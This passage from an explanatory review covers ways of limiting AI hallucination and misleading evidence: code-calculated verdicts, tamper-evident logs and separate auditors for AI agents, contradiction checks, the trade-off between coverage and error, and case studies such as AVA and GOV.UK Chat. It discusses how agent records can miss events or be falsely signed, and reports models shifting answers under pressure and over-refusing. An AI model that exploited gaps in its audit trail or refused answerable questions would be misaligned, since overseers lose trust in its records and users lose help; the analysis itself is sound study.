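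Newer models use the records much better. In a third experiment, each model read the transcript and the price list, extracted the facts, and gave its own verdict on the budget and timeline. Code then calculated a verdict from the same extracted facts. The table gives the strict accuracy of both verdicts.

| Model | Model's own verdict | Verdict calculated by code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 85% |
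| o3-mini | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 80% |

For the last two models, the code's advantage is within the margin of error. Balakavi attributes the gain to the calculation, not the format of the questions. But GPT-4o mini's own verdicts were right 43% of the time in this format, compared with 18% when it reasoned freely from the records. The narrower questions therefore seem to have helped too.

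For a capable model, then, the main benefit of the code is a structural guarantee. The model doesn't make the decision about the budget and timeline. It reports that the customer wants nine units and has $4,000, but it has no field for the representative's assurance that the order is affordable, so that assurance can't change the price list or the comparison, however persuasive it is. The guarantee doesn't cover the customer's authority and need, which the model still judges.

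The guarantee also assumes that the second source, the price list and policy, is correct and that the representative can't edit it. The quantity, budget and deadline still come from the transcript, and Balakavi points out that the code wouldn't catch a systematic error in extracting them.

Mistakes in the code can be just as damaging. Misreading the thresholds in the installation policy lowered accuracy on the development examples by about 50 points. When a product name matches nothing in the price list, the code reports no budget problem. Balakavi considers this safe because the code doesn't invent a price, but an over-budget order could get through. Sending such cases to a person would be safer.

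The approach needs an exact rule as well. Balakavi predicted that it would reach at least 85% on a second task, identifying the company regulation that a price quote violated. But no rule that Balakavi tried got above about 68%, because quotes with identical details had different expected answers. The successful results all come from one task with synthetic data, and Balakavi works for a company that sells software of this design.

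### Valid evidence that a model rejected

Rejecting sound evidence can be as harmful as accepting bad evidence. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) tested whether a model could recognise sound evidence about faults in software. It used 20 small Java programs that crash on certain inputs, and a tool that searches for such inputs. Each program came with one valid package of evidence, which reported an input that triggers the fault, and five corrupted packages, in which the tool misleadingly reported success. For example, one program crashes when its input is 0, and one of its corrupted packages described a search that left out 0. Other corrupted packages concerned an old version of the program or omitted a required check.

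Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, accepted only 0% to 3% of the corrupted packages across runs, but it also rejected 70% to 100% of the valid ones. A program that rejected everything would do about as well. The model's task was to judge the evidence, but the explanations that the researchers inspected suggest that it judged the program instead, rejecting correct evidence of a fault because the program had a fault.

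Ordinary software classified every package correctly by checking details such as the program version and the range of inputs against the requirements. This was easy because every corruption left a visible mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that the test was flawed because all the valid packages reported a fault and none of the corrupted ones did, so the model may have been reacting to the type of result rather than its validity.

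The same model was too lenient in another of the paper's experiments, where it declared the faulty programs safe in 11 of 12 attempts despite being given evidence of the fault. Software that could veto the model's approvals stopped these errors, but a veto could not restore the valid packages that the model had rejected in the evidence test. If software can check whether the evidence applies, it should make that decision without the model.

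### What a signature proves

Developers can also protect evidence against later changes. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. A person or program can then sign the hash with a secret key. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what such mechanisms can and can't establish:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
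|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record still matches the original | Whether the original was true or complete |
| Digital signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The record existed by that time | When the event itself happened |
| Log entry | The event passed through the logging software | Whether other events bypassed it |

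In the earlier example of the mislabelled blood sample, the hospital's software could hash, sign and timestamp the result, and every later check would pass. If somebody then changed the stored value from 2.4 to 1.1, the hash would no longer match. Tamper-evident records can therefore show whether a record has changed since the software captured it, but not whether it was true at that point.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals records of what AI agents do. The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested, but someone who controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The records included every expected call to a model or tool, but on average they covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios specified.

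A log can't reveal a missing event by itself. Brömme suggests comparing it with an independent list of the events that should be there:

C = M / N

N is the number of expected events, and M is the number of those with a valid log entry. If a ward's schedule lists 20 blood tests and the log contains 19 of them, C is 95%, and staff know to look for the missing one. If software took N from the log, it would calculate 19/19 and find no gap. Even a C of 100% doesn't rule out a test that was never on the schedule.

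### Second sources, contradiction checks and reviewers

Detecting a record that was false from the start takes new evidence, and the simplest way to get it is to consult more sources. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four related documents along with the altered one, it gave up a correct answer for the false one 38% of the time, down from 58%. But extra documents can also distract a model. When the original document was correct, adding four more reduced Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%.

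A source that directly contradicts the false one may help more. In *HealthContradict*, a false document alone made Meditron3 switch to a wrong answer in 23.5% of cases. When a correct document accompanied it, the rate was about 6%.

The model may still weigh the sources badly. According to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), models often detect a conflict internally but still give more weight to whichever source comes first. The order of the search results could then influence the answer. Sources can also share a mistake, as when several websites copy the same false page. Balakavi's design avoids both problems because the code always uses the price list, which the representative didn't write.

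Software can also keep a list of known disagreements. *ARCagent* (2026) does this for clinical guidelines on ME/CFS, a chronic illness that causes severe fatigue. Its registry records which passages disagree and on what claims, including passages from guidelines that newer versions have replaced. The system can then present both positions with their sources without relying on the model to detect the conflict, but only for disagreements that someone has registered.

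When there is no second source, a model can check a document against its stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to override documents that conflicted with established facts, and its accuracy on the altered documents rose from 63% to 73.5%. Accuracy reached 78.1% with a longer procedure, in which the model gives both the answer that the document implies and its own answer. If they conflict, it identifies the claim responsible and decides which answer to keep.

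Most of the improvement came from documents with changed names or contradictions. Accuracy on documents with changed dates rose only from 68.8% to 71.3%, which is within the margin of error. The longer procedure also helped three Claude models less, by 2 to 5 points.

These gains may not carry over to real misinformation. The longer procedure reached 88% with changed names. The model could answer only 44% of those questions without documents, so it probably relied partly on clues that remained in the text. Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have made them easier for it to detect.

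Such a check brings back the stored knowledge that withholding designs try to keep out of answers. A developer can limit the risk by letting the model flag a possible error but not supply a replacement. For example, the software could print the document's olanzapine dose exactly as written, with a fixed warning beside it that the dose differs from the model's figure. The doctor could then consult another source, and the model's wrong figure of 20 mg would never appear.

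A separate reviewer can look for evidence that the first model didn't have. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that evidence about an AI agent's actions should be kept separate from the agent, because the agent's fluent explanations may not reflect what produced its output. Brömme similarly separates the agents that do the work from those that record and audit it, and warns that an auditor's findings are also only claims. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper measures how well the separation works.

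Al Mamun and colleagues offer some evidence that a reviewer needs different information as well as a different role. They increased the number of model instances assessing the same warnings about programs from one to 50 and gave the instances different specialist roles. The 50 instances used 49 times as many tokens, but in most runs they still classified all four faulty programs as safe.

Wider access also exposes the reviewer to more documents that might be false or planted, and a reviewer that is a language model can invent things too. It is therefore safer to let the reviewer withhold an answer but not rewrite it. A mistaken objection would then cause a delay, but it couldn't add an invented figure to what the doctor reads.

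## What is lost in usefulness

The most visible drawback of withholding information from a language model is that some questions go unanswered. For example, when a reviewer wrongly withholds an answer from a doctor, the doctor has to do without it. A restricted system may also be unable to draw conclusions that its sources don't state, or to combine several sources into one account, and its answers can read like a series of extracts. Somebody also has to build the store of permitted material and keep it current.

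### Four replies to one question

Karpowicz gives the example of a user who asks what came out of diplomatic talks between two countries, A and B, in February 2025. The model knows that the countries held talks and that A wanted a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome. It could reply in four ways:

| Reply | What the user reads | What the reply gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The model has no information about the outcome | The two relevant facts it knows |
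| Invent | The talks led to an agreement that cut tariffs by 15% | Truthfulness, since nothing it knows supports this |
| Answer in part | The countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but the outcome is unknown | The complete answer that the user wanted |
| Be overcautious | The model isn't certain about any aspect of the talks | The known facts, and honesty about knowing them |

The partial answer seems best for most purposes, although Karpowicz notes that it may irritate users and that training tends to favour complete stories. The partial answer also goes slightly beyond the evidence, because A wanted a trade agreement but B may have come to discuss something else. A design that prints only stored facts would produce something like "A and B held talks. A sought a trade agreement. Outcome: not recorded." That is accurate but stilted, because it omits the small inference that joined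 the two facts. Such a design also couldn't add, as a diplomat might, that trade agreements usually take years, so a deal that month was unlikely.

Karpowicz expects a medical system to favour truthfulness and a writing tool to favour imagination. How strongly a system should favour either depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. A system can reach 100% by answering everything, however badly. The error rate among answered questions is just as easy to manipulate, because a system that answers one easy question and declines the rest has an error rate of zero. A comparison therefore needs both figures. Here are two invented systems that each receive the same 1,000 questions:

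| | Open system | Restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 850 | 665 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 35 |
| Declined | 0 | 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Error among answered questions | 15% | 5% |

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and a declined question counts for nothing. The open system is then worth 850 − 150c points and the restricted one 665 − 35c. The restricted system is better when

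665 − 35c > 850 − 150c

so c must exceed 185/115, or about 1.6. If a mistake only cancels out a right answer, the open system wins by 700 points to 630. If a mistake costs three times as much as a right answer is worth, the restricted system wins by 560 to 400. Once the cost passes 19, even the restricted system does more harm than good.

Declining a question usually also inconveniences the user, who has to find the answer elsewhere. Deducting 0.2 points for each declined question lowers the restricted system's score by another 60 points and raises the break-even penalty for a mistake from 1.6 to about 2.1.

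### A scoring rule with penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for benchmarks that makes the same trade-off explicit. Each question tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

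if it answers, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, and with 90% it costs 9. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but by the formula it should be 3.

The rule gives the same break-even point for the two invented systems. Suppose they give identical answers to the 700 questions both answer. On the other 300, the open system is right 185 times, so t is 61.7% and the penalty is about 1.6. If the penalty for a mistake is higher than that, those 300 extra answers do more harm than good on average.

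Some of the lost answers may still be worth having individually. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model should decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest. A withholding design declines when the store lacks the answer, so it can discard near-certain answers, such as "Canberra" in the earlier example, along with guesses.

Ideally the penalty for a mistake would match the real harm it causes. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and its users. The developer of a tax or hospital assistant knows more about both and can at least estimate the harm. Partial answers are harder to score, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.

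### Avoiding invalid output and covering all valid output

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that a model that learns what is valid only from valid examples must lose some range. In the paper's setting, a generator receives a growing random sample from an infinite set of valid statements. This set is one of a known list of candidates, but the generator isn't told which. The goal is for the generator to eventually achieve both consistency, where everything it can output is valid and new, and breadth, where it can output every valid statement it hasn't yet received.

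Whole numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that either every whole number is valid or only those at or above some floor are, and the lowest number in the sample is −12. Outputting −13 is an error if the floor is −12, but a generator that never goes below −12 misses infinitely many valid numbers if there is no floor. More examples don't settle which case holds, since a lower number could always turn up later. The generator can avoid invalid outputs by never going below the lowest number it has seen, but then it lacks breadth whenever there is no floor.

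The theorem covers every list of candidates for which no procedure is guaranteed to eventually identify the true set from valid examples. For such lists, no generator in a broad class can guarantee both consistency and breadth. The class includes any model that writes one token at a time, even with a code interpreter attached. The proof is by contradiction. If a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would exactly match the unseen part of the true set. Testing which statements it can output would then make it possible to identify the true set, which is impossible for these lists. Later work extended the result beyond this class of generators.

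Invalid examples remove the obstacle. If the generator has seen −12 as a valid example and is then given −13 as an invalid one, it can determine that the floor is −12. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve consistency and breadth together for any list of candidates, even an infinite one. They take this as support for training models on human feedback after pretraining.

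Partial breadth is another option. Kleinberg and Wei showed in earlier work that a generator can eventually stop producing invalid output and still cover half of the valid statements, ranked by importance, for example. The figure of half comes from their set-up, in which an opponent reveals valid statements one at a time and can claim about half of them first, so it isn't a forecast for real products. Their *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies a requirement for even coverage, with a fair share of every large region. Under this requirement, the best possible guarantee for some lists of candidates is zero. By analogy, a medical assistant could cover most of medicine while producing almost nothing about one group of diseases.

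We can infer little from these results about how often a real model must invent things, because a generator that produces one invalid statement in a billion still fails the test. The results also don't apply to a finite store that software can search completely. A program that only repeats memorised examples is a better guide to withholding designs. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) places such a program at one extreme, with no breadth, and a generator that can output any string at the other, with no protection against hallucination. Designers who use a store of quotations deliberately limit the protected items to stored text and leave breadth to the free text.

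### How coverage changes with the store

The World Bank's research assistant, AVA, shows how much coverage can depend on the size of the store. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed the assistant's use by over 2,200 people in 116 countries between May and August 2025. AVA retrieves passages from World Bank reports, and a language model writes an answer with links to the pages it cites. Another model checks the claims, and if the evidence is thin or contradictory, AVA declines to answer and explains why. AVA restricts its sources, but its text has no structural guarantee against hallucination.

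When the store held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40% to 70% of queries. In July 2025 the team expanded the store to more than 4,000 reports, and the refusal rate fell below 10% and stayed there. Missing documents therefore seem to have caused most of the earlier refusals. The lower rate doesn't show whether the additional answers were correct.

Coverage also depends on how a claim is presented. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a claim along with neutral evidence. When an earlier reply from the assistant had stated the claim confidently, the abstention rate of Google's Gemma fell by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on the claim, the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may come from replies saying that the model couldn't confirm the claim, which the study counts as abstentions. A refusal rate from a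 developer's own tests may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the model refuses users.

Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 users of AVA, and most welcomed its abstentions. One took them as signs of gaps in the research. Others rephrased their questions until they got an answer, and one found "I don't know" rude. Another said they would turn to Google after repeated refusals. If many users did that, the restricted system's low error rate would overstate its benefit, because some users would get wrong answers elsewhere to the questions it declined.

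The evidence that AVA saved time is weak. In the paper's headline result, sustained use is associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week. This appears to include a difference of about half an hour that already existed between returning and one-time users before the trial. Without that difference, the estimates are 1.8 and 3.3 hours, and neither is significant at the 5% level. Both groups reported that AI saved them less time at the end of the trial than at the start, but the figure fell further for one-time users.

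The trial's randomised comparison found no significant difference in time saved between people invited to use AVA and people on a waiting list. Only 11% of the invited group and 22% of the waiting group completed the final survey and were included in the analysis. Most of those waiting were using other AI tools, so the result suggests, at most, that AVA saved no more time than those tools.

### Trust in cited answers

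Seventeen of the 20 interviewees gave AVA's citations the highest rating for usefulness, but they typically opened a source only when a claim was surprising or contained a number. They reported no mismatches, although they would have been least likely to check a plausible false claim without a number.

Some users trusted AVA more than its design justifies. One said that it "does not fabricate", which the system can't guarantee because one model writes the text and another checks it. Because the material came from the World Bank, a policy analyst didn't worry about having done too little research. In the survey at the end of the trial, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. These are the impressions of people who chose to respond, and high trust is an advantage only if the answers are reliable. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' experiment with basketball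 summaries, links to sources made readers faster but no better at finding errors.

### The work of maintaining a store

The World Bank already had thousands of reports, but its team still had to extract text and tables from PDFs, preserve each document's structure, and give every paragraph and table cell a permanent identifier. Without these steps, AVA couldn't have linked a claim to the right place on a page.

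A store that changes needs continuing attention. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about UK government services, draws only on guidance from the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team built its first prototype in July 2023, almost three years before the official launch. The software filters out pages containing personal information and prioritises current, authoritative guidance. The team also reviewed every type of document on the site to decide which the search should favour. Because the chatbot covers so many topics, the team can't fix questions one by one, and each change has to work across the whole site.

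Any public chatbot would need some of this effort, such as testing for misuse. But an open system can fill a gap in the guidance from stored knowledge, with the risks that brings, while a restricted one cannot answer until someone writes the missing page.

### Looking up a policy

Looking up a policy suits a restricted system because the answer is usually already written down. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which over 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. In the first pilot, the chatbot didn't answer some questions it could have answered, because of how they were worded. The team then let it ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. If the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of questions within its scope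 get a fully accurate answer.

The Government Digital Service also found that GOV.UK Chat was more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, though it gives no figures. Restricting the chatbot's information may therefore even have helped. In a user survey, 73% found the chatbot useful, but only 45 people responded. The team quietly made it available to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026, and more than 7,800 people used it in about seven weeks. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports the same performance as in the pilot.

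The chatbot was slow, taking 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and people were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. It could show the beginning of an answer while still writing the rest, but the team would first have to redesign some of the safety checks. Any release check that needs the complete text makes users wait until the whole answer is written.

The guidance limits how much the chatbot can help people who ask how a rule applies to them. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, describes asking whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "no", but the rule depends on total income, and any other income could take the person over the £35,000 threshold. The chatbot mentioned the threshold later, so a user who stopped after the first line would have missed it. In another test,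 it wrongly replied that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax.

LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme has no upper income limit, although the scheme has a well-known cutoff at £100,000. The chatbot isn't supposed to give advice, but users could easily take replies like this as advice. The testers published selected examples, which don't establish an error rate.

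The restrictions also rule out some features. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that the chatbot offers no translation, because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. This avoids one kind of error but makes the chatbot less useful to people who don't read English well.

### Legal research

Restricting sources seems to have reduced accuracy only a little in legal research. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the three specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with web search, and scored 6 points higher for citations. Such tools often draw only on their own databases. Two of the three could not find suitable sources for a combined ten questions, out of about 200 each, and ChatGPT could not for eight.

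ChatGPT gave better sources than the specialist tools when a question needed the latest material. The specialist tools also did worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, which require combining sources, than on other questions. ChatGPT did about as well on both, though only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment, it sometimes earned partial marks by reporting this and then answering from stored knowledge, which a strict design would forbid.

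The result also doesn't show that stricter designs would lose as little usefulness, because these tools restrict the sources but still let a model word the answer, which can cause serious problems. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including hallucinated citations, missed legal nuances and incomplete text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) warns that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes rapidly, and that each study covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time.

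A lawyer who gets no answer loses some research time, but one who files a false citation can face sanctions. *Commit or Abstain?* points out that someone also has to check the filing and the court may have to hold a hearing. A wrong answer in law therefore probably does far more than 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which would justify a considerable loss of coverage.

### Patient records and open-ended advice

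Abstention works less well for summarising a patient's record than for looking up a policy, because the doctor hasn't asked a specific question that the system could decline to answer. The system can instead leave something out, and the doctor may not be able to tell whether the summary omits something or the patient's history was uneventful. Coverage is therefore best measured by the share of important facts that the summary includes.

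For the kidney patient, a system that only prints entries could show both creatinine results and the date of any new prescription in the record. It couldn't point out that creatinine rose after the prescription, so the doctor would have to notice this. That is easy with three entries, but with 300 it could take longer than the doctor has. A model could describe the connection as free text in a separate box, but it might suggest a cause that the record doesn't support.

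Open-ended advice loses the most usefulness under restriction. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad, a store can supply the visa fee and the tax rates, but not a judgment of how they compare with leaving an elderly parent. A system that required support for every sentence would leave most of the question unanswered. The harm from a mistake also varies more than in the other tasks. A bad suggestion for the name of a café wastes a few seconds, while bad advice about stopping a medicine could be fatal.

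Some of AVA's users handled this by using general assistants such as ChatGPT to develop ideas, outline documents and polish their language, and using AVA for facts that needed a citation. This gives them both broad help and sourced facts, as long as they add the facts last. A general assistant asked to polish a paragraph containing AVA's figures can change those figures, and AVA's checks no longer apply.
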